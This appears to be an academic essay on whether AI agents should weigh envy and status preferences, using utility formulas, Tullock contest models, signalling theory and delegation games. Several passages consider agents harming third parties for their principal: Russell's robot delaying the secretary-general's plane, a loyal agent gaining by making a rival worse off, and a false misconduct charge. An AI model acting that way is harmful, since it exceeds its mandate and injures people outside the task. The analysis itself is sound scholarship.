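Even when h is zero, Ben is protected only from efforts to lower his rank for its own sake. The vacant chair would give Ana a higher salary, more time for research and better students. Those are good for her whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or the items on a plausible list of goods, so an agent that cared only about her welfare would still try to get her the chair, and if it succeeded, Ben would not get it.

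## Should an AI give status preferences any weight?

An AI that works for both Ana and Ben, unlike one that works only for Ana, has to decide whether her wish to outrank him should count, because it must decide how much of his well-being to give up for her satisfaction. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell discusses this case and tentatively suggests that machines might give pride and envy little or no weight.

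### Caring, envy and pride

Russell imagines two people, Alice and Bob, and writes Alice's utility as her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's. If the factor is 0.5, Alice would give up one point of her own well-being if Bob gained more than two. If it is zero, she is selfish and would take everything Bob has if she could get away with it. If it is negative, she is happier when he is worse off, even if nothing else in her life changes. Russell calls this negative altruism.

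An AI that adds up people's utilities will favour those whom others care about. Suppose Bob cares about Alice's well-being half as much as his own, and Alice does not care about Bob's at all. A point of well-being for Alice adds 1.5 to the total, because Bob enjoys it too, while a point for Bob adds only 1. Bob therefore ends up with less because he is nicer. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with this and would resist a transfer from Alice to himself. That seems too optimistic, because if the AI has already maximised the total, a small transfer leaves it unchanged, and Bob's utility rises by as much as Alice's falls.

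Russell thinks negative altruism comes less often from sadism than from envy and pride. The economist Jeffrey Sachs once told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and a child in a flood, and who said he was fairly happy because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. A bereaved man may have meant this as a bitter joke, but Russell also has a mathematical argument. Let C be Alice's caring factor, E the strength of her envy and P the strength of her pride. Her utility is then

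u = w_A + C × w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

which is the same as

u = (1 + E + P)w_A + (C − E − P)w_B

Envy and pride both reduce the number in front of Bob's well-being, just as malice would. If C is 0 and E + P is 1, Alice's utility is 2w_A − w_B. Halving this doesn't change her ranking of outcomes, and it gives w_A − 0.5w_B, which also describes someone who never compares herself with Bob but gains half a point of pleasure for each point he loses, so the two women would make the same choices. Russell acknowledges that the formula is oversimplified, since people usually envy what they can see, such as possessions, and may not notice how hard the owner worked for them.

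In Ana's case, C is her fondness for Ben, and E + P is how much the gap between them matters to her. Russell worries that an AI could not separate the two. Suppose her fondness is 0.8 and E + P is 0.2, so that her utility is 1.2w_A + 0.6w_B. She would give up a point of her own well-being for anything over two points for Ben, and so would a less fond Ana with a C of 0.5 and no envy. To ignore the envy and respect the fondness, an AI would have to do more for Ben in the first case, but it could not tell from Ana's choices which case it was in. Card and colleagues found that people gained little from learning they were ahead, so how Ana treats Ben while he is behind may show her fondness with less envy mixed in, which would partly solve the problem.

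Russell also worries that people may need pride and envy for their self-esteem, especially in the form of self-respect and admiration for others. He cites social identity theorists, who trace self-esteem partly to a person's standing within a group and partly to the group's standing among other groups. An AI can allow for this without counting the wish to be ahead. If Ana is miserable when Ben overtakes her, her misery lowers w, which the AI still counts. It can then look for a way to cheer her up without making Ben worse off.

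In the book, Russell describes ignoring pride and envy as something "we might propose". In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides for a talk, he says more bluntly to "zero out" such preferences.

### Which preferences to leave out

The proposal goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who believed that a person's own preferences are the only test of what is good for that person. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he nevertheless adjusted those preferences in two ways. He replaced preferences based on mistakes with better-informed ones, and he excluded some that might survive this correction, namely "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He thought that all moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt another out of spite. He still counted someone with hostile feelings as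 a member of the moral community, but gave no weight to the hostile part of their personality.

This does not exclude every interest in status. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, lists social status among the things people really want, along with money, success, love and respect. Ana's wish for her colleagues' admiration would therefore count, but a wish for Ben's next book to fail would not. Her wish to be better known than Ben is harder to classify, because it gives her a reason to welcome his failures even if she bears him no ill will. Harsanyi knew that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate, and said that finding a satisfactory one would be a major step forward.

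The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin classified preferences by what they are about rather than by the feeling behind them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains that he distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, or because he despises them. Dworkin thought a utilitarian should count the applicant's interest in a place but not his contempt for black students.

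Dworkin's rule would also exclude kind external preferences, such as Ana's fondness for Ben. This avoids Russell's difficulty, because an AI that ignores both her fondness and her envy doesn't need to know how much of each she has. It also means that a father's love for his newborn daughter would give the AI no extra reason to help her. The rule doesn't clearly settle what to do about rank, because, as Chang points out, Dworkin never says what counts as a good. Ana's wish to be the best-known researcher in her field is a personal preference if that position is a good, but it is at least partly external if it is about how admiration should be divided between her and Ben.

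Dworkin called the counting of external preferences "double counting", because a person's chances would then depend on how much others liked or despised them as well as on what others wanted for themselves. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving these preferences out undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase assumes what it needs to prove. Dworkin's better argument is that utilitarianism weighs everyone's preferences equally and so cannot be neutral towards a Nazi's preference that some people's should count for less. But this argument doesn't carry over easily to ordinary rivalry, because Ana can want to beat Ben while fully accepting that his interests matter as much as hers.

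The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in his 1986 essay *Laundering preferences* that a morality based only on how much satisfaction people get cannot distinguish a starving person's gain from being fed from the same person's gain from indulging a sadistic wish. He proposed "input filters," which remove certain kinds of preference before the rest are added up, and the essay's title gave this general practice its name.

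Russell's phrase "little or no weight" leaves open whether a filter should remove envy or only reduce it. This matters when many people envy the same person. Suppose 2,000 researchers compare themselves with one famous colleague, and each gains 0.01 when she loses a point of well-being. Together they gain 20 and she loses 1, so an AI that counted their envy in full would have reason to make her life worse. If it counted their envy at a tenth of its strength, their gain would count as 2, which is still more than her loss. Chang makes the same point about a persecuted minority, which no partial discount protects if the majority is large enough. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought every preference should count, dismissed such examples as too fantastic to test a moral theory. His reply is weaker here because mild envy of a famous colleague is realistic.

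### What an AI does if it leaves nothing out

Suppose an AI counts every preference and gives everyone's utility equal weight, so that it tries to maximise the sum. Each person's utility is u = w + p(w − average w), as before, but p can now differ between people. When one person gains a point of well-being, the comparison adds that person's own p to the total, while the rise in the average costs the group as a whole the average p. The total therefore changes by

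1 + (the person's own p) − (the average p)

This is the weight the AI gives to that person's well-being. If everyone has the same p, the positional terms cancel and every weight is 1. The AI then makes the same choices as one that ignores status, whether p is 0.1 or 10, so Harsanyi's exclusion would make no difference.

If people differ in how much they care about status, the AI favours those who care most. Suppose Ana's p is 1 and Ben's is 0, so the average is 0.5. Ana's weight is then 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5. The table shows the result if the AI divides 100 hours of help between them and each doubling of a person's hours adds the same amount to their well-being.

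| What the AI does | Weight of Ana's w | Weight of Ben's w | Hours for Ana | Hours for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves only Ana | 1.5 | −0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Serves both and counts her p in full | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| Serves both and counts half her p | 1.25 | 0.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Serves both and ignores her p | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Ben loses half of his equal share merely because his colleague cares about rank and he doesn't, whereas Bob lost out for being kind. If Ben noticed, he would have a reason to become more competitive or to pretend to be. An AI that learns preferences from behaviour might then see him checking Ana's citation count and infer that he cares about rank.

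It can get worse for people who don't care about status. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a p of 2 and their friend Cleo has a p of 0. The average p is 4/3, so Cleo's weight is −1/3. When she gains a point, the group's average rises by a third of a point, and Ana and Ben lose two thirds of a point each, which together is more than she gained. An impartial AI would therefore try to make Cleo worse off, even though she doesn't mind how well the others do. This can happen only if the average p is above 1. About half of the respondents in Solnick and Hemenway's survey had a p above 0.4, which gives little reason to expect an average that high, but Luttmer's happiness data would imply one if taken literally.

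The cancellation also requires people to compare themselves with each other equally. The star with 2,000 envious colleagues would have a very low weight even if everyone in the field were equally envious by temperament, because her colleagues compare themselves with her far more than she compares herself with them.

All this assumes that the AI can compare one person's utility with another's. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more pleasure from resources than other people do that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. Ana, with her weight of 1.5, is a mild version. One method of comparison that Russell mentions puts everyone on the same scale, from 0 for immediate death to 1 for the happiest possible life. A similar rescaling removes Ana's advantage. If each person's w can be anything from 0 to 10, Ana's utility ranges from −5 to 15 and Ben's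 from 0 to 10. After the AI rescales both to run from 0 to 1, a point of well-being adds 0.075 to the total whether Ana or Ben gets it. In larger groups, people with a higher p would get less weight than the rest.

The people who care most about status gain only if an AI counts satisfying their stronger preferences as producing more satisfaction. Russell suspects that people's preference scales do not usually differ by very large factors, and that machines could gradually learn about them. An AI that ignores status preferences (p) would still have to compare Ana's comfort (w) with Ben's, but it would not have to decide whether someone who cares about both rank and comfort has more at stake than someone who cares only about comfort.

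With this formula, an AI that ignores p and looks only at w would still approve every change that the whole group wanted. If a change raises everyone's utility, envy included, each person's w must rise by more than p/(1 + p) times the rise in the average w. These fractions are all below 1, so the average must rise, and so must each person's w. Chang discusses a related argument by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, that anyone who gives weight to fairness must sometimes make everyone worse off. His answer is to let unanimous preferences override fairness, a rule that an AI ignoring p doesn't need.

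### Is ignoring envy a failure to serve people?

One objection to setting status preferences aside is that an AI built to give people what they value should not correct their values first. If some people want status for its own sake, telling them that they really want something else denies that they have the preference. Forbidding the AI to change its own goal of serving human values would be pointless if it could first remove the values it found inconvenient. Developers would also have to explain how the AI distinguishes a value it may set aside from one it must respect.

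Harsanyi's proposal avoids part of this objection because it excludes envious preferences from the calculation without calling them mistaken or removing them from anyone's mind. Ana can still want to outrank Ben and work at it herself, but the AI does not count her wish as a reason to leave him worse off. If the AI tried to talk millions of people out of their ambitions, the objection would apply in full. Russell hopes that change may come more gently, as people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines become less proud and envious themselves.

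It is harder to say who should draw up the list of exclusions. Russell writes that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be, but he also allows designers "a (cautious) thumb on the scales" against negative altruism. Most people would accept this for sadism, but they might not for a wish as common as Ana's. An AI company could also use the same power to exclude preferences that it merely disliked.

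The philosopher Protasi, in *The Things We Envy*, gives a different reason for hesitation: envy is often an appropriate response to something of real value. She defines it as a painful reaction to being worse off than a similar person in something that matters to one's sense of identity. Kant and many others have held that envy is always misplaced, because how well a person is doing does not depend on how well others are doing. Protasi replies that much human goodness is comparative. Fifty years ago, a father was good enough if he didn't beat his children and came home for dinner, and people now expect more partly because other fathers do more. She accepts that some goods, such as the sound of birds on a sunny winter morning, involve no comparison, but thinks a conception of goodness without any comparison would be unrecognisable.

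Protasi also distinguishes kinds of envy by what they lead people to do. Someone with aggressive envy tries to take the good from the person who has it, and someone with spiteful envy tries to spoil it. Inert envy leads only to sulking. Someone with emulative envy cares more about the good than about the other person and believes they can get it for themselves. In her example, a person envies a sibling's ability to forgive a narcissistic parent and learns to forgive as well, without anyone losing anything.

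An AI that excluded everything people call envy would therefore exclude some wishes it ought to help with. If Ana envies Ben's skill with statistics and wants to acquire it, she is asking for a higher w, and her agent can find her a good course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* questions whether such "emulative envy" is really envy. If Ana cares only about the skill, her feeling seems closer to longing. If the gap between her and Ben also bothers her, his losing the skill would also help, so she must want that at least a little. One test is whether her distress would fade if he lost it.

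The entry also describes a "decent envier", who has such a desire but would not secretly push a button to deprive the rival, perhaps out of affection or because it would be a rotten thing to do. An agent that looked for Ana's hidden desires and tried to satisfy them might push the button for her, but it would serve her better by noticing that she would refuse to push it.

Protasi's argument makes it more plausible that being ahead of Ben can be good for Ana, and not just something she wants. It does much less to show that an AI serving both of them should put her ahead, because being ahead would be just as good for Ben. Rawls described an exception, in which inequality is so great that it destroys the self-respect of those at the bottom. He thought their envy would then be excusable and that satisfying it would make them better off. An impartial AI would have a reason to narrow such a gap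 even if it ignored envy, because it would count the loss of self-respect as a loss of well-being.

### Who would buy an impartial agent?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two senses in which an AI can be aligned. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever this does to others. It has social alignment if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In *Human Compatible*, a robot called Robbie learns that his owner, Harriet, has arranged to meet the UN secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary dinner, and solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Robbie is directly aligned with Harriet if she doesn't care about the other passengers. If she cared about them as much as about herself, pursuing her goals would make him socially aligned too.

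Ana's loyal agent has direct alignment, and it can also have social alignment even when Ben loses. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two companies whose AI systems compete for customers. Each system harms the other company, but society accepts this so long as the companies obey the law and consumers benefit. Social alignment therefore permits Ana's agent to help her write a better paper than Ben's, but rules out a false charge of misconduct, which almost everyone would condemn. Society has no settled view on some actions between these two, perhaps including the thousand letters to conference organisers. Korinek and Balwit accept that society often disagrees like this, and that social alignment then gives an AI no instruction to follow.

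A fully impartial agent would be hard to sell. Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry after a long day and asking her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. No company would build a robot that nobody would buy, so the people in Somalia would get no help either. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid for him, or that society might compensate her for the time he spends on others. Some developers also instruct their AI, in written rules, to help its user while giving some weight to other people.

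An agent that is loyal enough to Ana will harm Ben just to put her further ahead, but only if it counts her wish for rank. Suppose it multiplies her utility by a loyalty factor L and adds Ben's, with her p at 1 and his at 0 as in the table. The weight of his well-being is then 1 − L/2. This is 0.5 at L = 1, where the agent is impartial, and zero at L = 2. Above that, the agent gains by making him worse off. If it ignores Ana's p, his weight stays at 1 however large L is. He might well still lose the chair, because at L = 10 the agent would let him lose nearly ten points to gain her one.

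An agent can therefore be loyal enough that people will buy it without being hostile to its owner's rivals. Such an agent would probably satisfy most customers, who want help with things like work and dinner. But a customer who buys an agent mainly to outrank a colleague would have a reason to choose a company whose agents still give weight to that wish.

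## What happens to a status contest when every contestant has an AI agent?

If Ana buys an agent to outrank Ben, he has a reason to buy one too, and so does everyone else who wants the vacant chair. Economists model such situations as contests, in which people spend money or effort to raise their chance of winning a limited prize. The standard model goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, and others have applied it to lobbying, lawsuits and wars. It predicts that equally good agents would multiply the researchers' efforts without improving anyone's chance of getting the chair or saving anyone money.

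### The standard contest

Suppose n researchers compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Each chooses an amount of effort, which could consist of applications, talks or publicity, and pays c for each unit in time and money. In Tullock's model, a researcher's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If Ana puts in 20 units and her rivals put in 80 between them, she has a 20% chance. With x for her effort and y for her rivals' total, her expected payoff is

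V × x/(x + y) − c × x

One more unit raises her chance of winning by about y/(x + y)², which shrinks as x grows. She should keep adding effort until the extra chance is worth only what it costs her:

V × y/(x + y)² = c

If the researchers are all alike, they all choose the same x. Then y is (n − 1)x, total effort is nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c. Solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/(n²c)

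At this level nobody can do better by changing only their own effort, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Corchón's *The theory of contests* proves that the equilibrium is unique for a broader class of contests. Together the researchers spend n × c × x, which equals (n − 1)V/n. This total doesn't depend on the cost c, because when effort becomes cheaper, people buy enough more of it to spend as much as before.

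The table applies these formulas to ten researchers competing for a chair worth 100, when AI agents lower the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to 0.1. Somebody also has to read or judge what the researchers produce, at a cost of 0.05 per unit.

| | Without agents (c = 1) | With agents (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher's effort | 9 | 90 |
| Each researcher's chance | 10% | 10% |
| Researchers' total spending | 90 | 90 |
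| Cost of reading it all | 4.5 | 45 |
| Total cost | 94.5 | 135 |

With or without agents, each researcher spends 9 on a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, and so gains 1 on average. If they drew lots, they would each gain 10 on average. With agents, the people who read the applications are much worse off, and awarding a chair worth 100 uses up 135. The researchers have no reason to take the readers' burden into account.

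The amount people spend also depends on how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. In a variant that Corchón discusses, each person's chance depends on their effort raised to a power ε, and total spending becomes ε(n − 1)V/n. At ε = 0.5, the ten researchers would spend a total of 45 instead of 90. ε would be lower if an overloaded committee only skimmed the applications, and higher if the committee's own AI picked up small differences between them.

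Agents could also attract more contestants. Corchón describes a contest that people join as long as they expect to gain at least as much as they would from doing something else. With n contestants and a prize worth V, each gains V/n² on average. If the prize is worth 100 and competing means giving up something worth 1, ten people join. If agents did most of the work and competing meant giving up only 0.25, twenty people would join. Together they would spend 95, and each would have a 5% chance of winning.

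*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which participants put in more effort than the equilibrium formula predicts, sometimes spending more in total than the prize was worth. So 90 may be an underestimate for human contestants.

### Why Ana and Ben both buy an agent

If only Ana and Ben compete and neither has an agent, each puts in 25 units of effort at a cost of 25. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so each gains 25 on average. If only Ana has an agent, and it halves her cost of effort, each spends about 22.2 under the same stopping rule. Ana's money buys twice as much effort as Ben's, so she wins two thirds of the time. Her expected payoff is about 66.7 − 22.2 = 44.5, and Ben's is about 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1.

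If Ben buys an agent too, he and his rival each put in 50 units at a cost of 25. Each again has an even chance of winning and a payoff of 25, minus the agent's fee.

| | Ben has no agent | Ben has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has no agent | Ana 25, Ben 25 | Ana 11, Ben 44 − fee |
| Ana has an agent | Ana 44 − fee, Ben 11 | Ana 25 − fee, Ben 25 − fee |

If Ben has no agent, Ana gains about 19 from buying one, before the fee. If he has one, she gains about 14, because buying her own keeps her from falling behind. So at any fee below 14, she does better by buying an agent whatever he does, and the same is true for him. If the fee is 10, both end up with 15, although they could have had 25 each by buying nothing. At a fee between 14 and 19, buying is worthwhile for only one of them, and whoever buys first keeps the advantage.

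A company with no competitors could charge Ana and Ben almost 14 each, leaving each with about 11. It could charge more for a better agent. If the agent cut the cost of effort to a tenth, someone without one would have little chance against someone with one, so Ana and Ben would each pay up to 24 and keep less than 1. The company would earn even more by charging nearly 58, though only one of them would buy at that price. In this model, selling to one customer is more profitable than selling to both once the agent cuts costs by more than a factor of five.

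Competition between AI companies would lower the fee. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models companies that sell help with job applications and similar work. When two or more offer the same technology and have already paid to develop it, they charge no membership fee and price usage at the cost of computing power. But if companies have to recover their development costs, a second one may never enter the market. Even if the agents were free, Ana and Ben would only return to the 25 each that they started with.

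### Positional arms races

Frank calls competition of this kind a positional arms race, by analogy with rival countries. Citizens of a country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but a country with fewer weapons could lose its independence. Both countries therefore spend more on weapons and less on their citizens, and neither becomes safer. Such a race doesn't require envy. In the examples so far, Ana and Ben compete only because they both want the chair.

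A wish to be ahead makes contestants spend more. Suppose p, the strength of the positional concern, is 1 for both Ana and Ben, and they compare only who has the chair. Winning gives Ana the chair, worth 100, and a lead of 100, while losing puts her 100 behind. Winning rather than losing is now worth 300 to her instead of 100, so without agents she and Ben would each spend 75, or 150 in total for a chair worth 100. On average each would end up 25 points worse off than if the chair had never existed, but neither could gain by dropping out, because the other would then be certain to get it.

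If they cared just as much about how their leisure and savings compared, every point Ana spent would also reduce her lead by a point, and she and Ben would each spend only 37.5.

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, study a contest with no single prize. People with different incomes decide how much to spend on one visible good, and each cares how their consumption of it ranks against everyone else's. Everyone spends too much on the good, and since richer people spend more, everyone gets the rank that their income would have given them anyway. When the society becomes richer, almost everyone spends more on the good, and people at any given income are worse off than people with that income were before. Hopkins and Kornienko's 2002 working paper adds that the good takes a larger share of people's income. Most people's incomes rise, so this doesn't mean that growth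 makes everybody worse off. But someone whose income stayed the same while AI enriched everyone else would have to spend more to keep their rank, or lose it.

Frank believes that such races also spread down from the top, in what he calls an expenditure cascade. The median new house in the United States grew from less than 1,600 square feet in 1980 to more than 2,100 in 2001. He says this is over twice the increase that traditional theories predict from income growth. In his account, the richest people built bigger houses, then those just below them wanted bigger ones too, and so on down the scale.

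Hopkins and Kornienko's model, in which people care only about rank, can't produce a cascade of spending from the top down. As *Cardinal Sins?* explains, such people have to stay ahead of those below them, so a change at the top alone doesn't affect what poorer people spend. If people instead care about how far behind they are, more spending at the top can make everyone else spend more. The two models therefore predict different outcomes if only the most famous researchers have agents. In the rank model, junior researchers would carry on as before, while in the other they would work harder to avoid falling further behind. The participants who bought worthless stickers in Freer and colleagues' experiment did not behave as if they cared only about rank, which is some evidence for a cascade.

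### The better agent as a positional good

In the contest between Ana and Ben, their chances depend only on the ratio of their costs. Ana wins two thirds of the time whether a unit of effort costs her 0.5 and Ben 1, or her 0.05 and Ben 0.1. This makes an agent used in a contest a positional good itself. Ben's agent could be ten times better than last year's, but his chances would not improve if Ana's agent had improved as much.

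*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways people's access to agents can differ: whether they can get one, how good it is, and how many they can run. The paper compares running many agents to directing a workforce. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a single stronger one, although each additional copy of the same agent helps less. Companies can charge extra for stronger reasoning and for large numbers of agents, so Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents while inequality persists in the most valuable uses.

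Early tests suggest that better agents get better deals for their users. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think differences between agents could matter more than similar differences between human negotiators, because agents can deal with each other much more often. They also consider it plausible that agents will negotiate faster and faster, as computers already do in high-frequency trading. Ben would then need an agent that was fast as well as clever.

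Lacking an agent hurts a contestant more when she has more rivals. If one of ten researchers halves her costs, her chance of getting the chair rises from 10% to about 53%, and everyone else's falls to about 5%. If the other nine halve theirs and she doesn't, she should give up, because even her first unit of effort would cost more than the added chance of winning is worth. By Corchón's condition for staying in a contest, she should drop out once the other nine have cut their costs by a ninth.

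However, a lopsided contest wastes less. Ana and Ben spend 50 between them when their costs are equal, 44 when hers are half of his, and 17 when hers are a tenth of his, because he barely competes and she can win with little effort. Giving Ben an agent as good as Ana's would therefore make the contest fairer but raise their total spending. Lopsidedness has a similar effect in contests with many rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) explains that a lucky early win can make an even race lopsided, and proves that the contestants' total effort never uses up the full value of the prize.

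Agents could also reduce existing inequalities. Suppose that before AI, Ana could afford a human assistant who halved her cost of effort, and Ben couldn't. If cheap agents lower the cost of effort to 0.1 for both, Ben's chance of winning rises from a third to a half. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls it an open question whether inequality between agents is more troubling than today's inequalities, and predicts that agents will give people more power against online platforms.

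Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones. This would work well for much of what people need, because an agent that fills in a benefits form correctly is just as useful to its owner if someone else has a better one. In a contest, however, the guaranteed agent would help Ben only if it reduced Ana's advantage over him. If everyone were entitled to an agent that lowered the cost of effort to 0.1, and Ana paid for one that lowered it to 0.05, she would still win two thirds of the time.

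### When the extra effort is useful

In the contests described so far, effort only decides who wins. But researchers also compete by making discoveries, which benefit people who have no interest in the chair. Henderson, in *Some status games are worth playing*, reports the economist Roger Congleton's argument that some status games are wasteful while others help people outside them, so a society should be careful about which ones it rewards. Corchón similarly distinguishes contests that a welfare-minded planner would stop, such as a fight over a monopoly, from contests the planner might subsidise, such as research.

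Agents magnify either kind. In the example with ten researchers, they raised total effort from 90 to 900 units. If each unit benefited other people by 0.05, after subtracting the effort of reading it, the total benefit to them would rise from 4.5 to 45. An agent that helps Ana run more experiments could easily have this effect, but one that sends more letters to conference organisers probably wouldn't.

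Effort can also make the prize itself bigger, for example if good papers by all the candidates attract more funding for the chair. Suppose each unit of effort adds an amount a to the prize. Ana's expected payoff is then

(V + a(x + y)) × x/(x + y) − c × x = V × x/(x + y) − (c − a) × x

This is the original contest with a cost of c − a instead of c. The average payoff, V/n², does not depend on the cost, so the researchers gain nothing from the larger prize. If a is 0.05 in the example with ten researchers, agents raise the value of the chair from about 105 to 190 and total spending from about 95 to 180, so the difference remains 10.

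The result holds only while a is smaller than c. If agents lowered the cost of effort so far that each unit added more to the prize than it cost, contestants would want to work without limit, and the model would have no equilibrium. In practice something else, such as the amount of funding available, would stop them.

### When effort no longer shows who is better

A university also holds a contest to find out who the better researcher is. It can learn this from the contestants' effort if effort costs abler people less. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) assumes this in its model of job applications. Suppose Ana is the better researcher, and a unit of effort costs her 1 and Ben 2. She gets the chair two thirds of the time. If agents lower the cost to 0.5 for both, she gets it only half the time, as she would if the university tossed a coin, and the two of them spend a total of 50 instead of 44.

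In Tullock's model the committee simply responds to effort. A more realistic committee would use the application to judge the candidate's ability, and economists call effort meant to demonstrate ability signalling. Suppose being thought able is worth 10 hours of work to a candidate, and each unit of polish on an application takes an able candidate 1 hour and a less able one 2. An able candidate can prove their ability with five units, which take 5 hours, because a less able one would need all 10 hours to match them. If AI cuts these times to 0.8 hours and 1 hour, the able candidate needs ten units, which take 8 hours. Proving ability then takes longer, even though each unit takes less time. If AI made the two times equal, proving ability would take 10 hours, as much as it was worth.

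Vaccari finds the same effect in a more detailed model, in which an AI company can profit from improving its tool for less able users. More able users then have to buy more assistance to stand out. This can leave society worse off even though employers still judge everyone's ability correctly. When standing out costs more than it is worth, more and less able candidates may send the same application, so employers can't use it to tell them apart. Evidence that is harder to imitate with AI, such as a supervised work trial, can help employers distinguish candidates again if they have the capacity to collect it.

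*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models people who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Less able people buy more of it, so the most able have to produce more to stay ahead. Unless AI is very cheap, they also work harder than they did before. If the output has no value beyond what it reveals about the person, as with a student's exercises, none of these people gain from access to AI as long as employers can still tell them apart, and any gain to society goes to the AI producers. If the output is useful in its own right and AI is cheap enough, everyone gains.

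*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) shows that, in a standard class of models, such signalling wastes a share β/(β + σ) of the prize. Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when others think a person is 1% abler, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the person really is 1% abler. In the textbook case both are 1, so people waste half the prize. When N people compete for one prize, β grows with N, and in the simplest version the wasted share is (N − 1)/N, the same as in Tullock's contest, or 90% for ten people.

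If AI makes a signal cheaper by the same proportion for everyone, this share does not change, just as c made no difference to total spending. But if AI helps less able people more, σ falls and the share rises. With two contestants, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the share from 50% to 67%.

If signals become so uninformative that people stop sending them, employers lose information but nobody wastes effort on signalling. Frankel and Kartik compare outcomes with and without signalling in a model where employers invest more in workers they believe to be more able. When β and σ are both 2, signalling is worth the effort only if the standard deviation of ability is larger than its average, which requires very large differences between people. Ana and Ben are probably much closer in ability than that, so by this measure the university would do better to choose between them by lottery.

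## Can every agent be loyal and every principal still lose?

In the contest for the chair, Ana's and Ben's agents did what their principals wanted, but the two researchers ended up no better off than before they bought the agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* offers a way to check whether better agents would have avoided this, because it separates problems between a person and their agent from problems between the agents. In a delegation game, each of several principals has one agent, and only the agents act.

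### Four measures

Suppose two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a seafront road. If a car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted to see the sea, the passenger has failed to control it. If both cars take the motorway and get stuck in the traffic they create, the cars have failed to cooperate, even if each did what its passenger wanted. The paper splits both control and cooperation into alignment and capability, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

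Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its own principal's. To calculate it, one subtracts a central value from each utility function, divides by the size of the remaining variation, and measures the distance d between the two results. The score is 1 − d/2, which is 1 if agent and principal rank all outcomes, and gambles between them, the same way, and 0 if they rank them in opposite order. In the paper's version of the road example, the two cars score 1/3 and 5/6.

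Individual capability is the share of the available utility that an agent obtains, given what the others do. If Ana's agent could earn between 0 and 10, depending on how it responds to Ben's agent, and it earns 8, its capability is 0.8.

Collective alignment measures how closely all the players' preferences match. It compares each player's rescaled preferences with the rescaled total of everyone's preferences, and gives more weight to players with more at stake. It reaches 1 only if everyone has the same preferences.

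Collective capability is how much better the agents do together than they would if each looked after only itself. If selfish play gives an average of 2 and the best achievable average is 10, agents that reach 8 have a collective capability of 0.75. The score is the same whether they get there through promises, norms or institutions.

### Perfect loyalty with almost everything lost

The paper's Lemma 2 proves that individual alignment and individual capability can both be perfect while the principals lose almost everything at stake. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither competes than if both do. The paper scales the principals' average payoff so that it would be 1 if everyone somehow got their own best outcome and 0 if everyone got their own worst. Mutual restraint gives 1 − x/2, and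 the only equilibrium, in which both compete, gives x/2, where x can be arbitrarily small.

With x at 0.02, each principal would get 0.99 if both agents held back, but both compete and each principal gets 0.01. Each agent competes because this earns its principal 0.01 more, whatever the other agent does. A more loyal or more competent agent would make the same choice.

Rank can produce the same result, but only if the effort of competing for it makes people worse off. Suppose first that it doesn't, and that Ana and Ben care only about which of them ranks higher. Each has an agent that makes either a high or a low effort. If one agent makes more effort, its principal comes first and gets 1, and the other principal gets −1. If both make the same effort, Ana and Ben tie and get 0 each.

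The two players' payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome. The rescaled total is therefore 0 everywhere, each player's preferences are at a distance of 1 from it, and collective alignment is 1 − 1 = 0. The average payoff would be 1 if both could come first, but it is 0 in every possible outcome. Cooperation can't help because no outcome has a higher total than any other.

Now suppose that high effort costs 0.5. The table gives Ana's payoff first.

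| | Ben's agent makes a low effort | Ben's agent makes a high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent makes a low effort | 0, 0 | −1, 0.5 |
| Ana's agent makes a high effort | 0.5, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Ana gets 0.5 more if her agent makes a high effort, whatever Ben's agent does, and the same is true for Ben. Both agents therefore make a high effort, and the principals tie and get −0.5 each. They would also have tied, without that loss, if neither agent had made a high effort.

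How much they lose depends on the cost of effort. The next table shows the average payoff per person for several costs. Its last column gives the loss as a share of the distance between everyone's worst outcome and everyone's best, as in Lemma 2. Collective alignment uses the distance measure from the paper's experiments.

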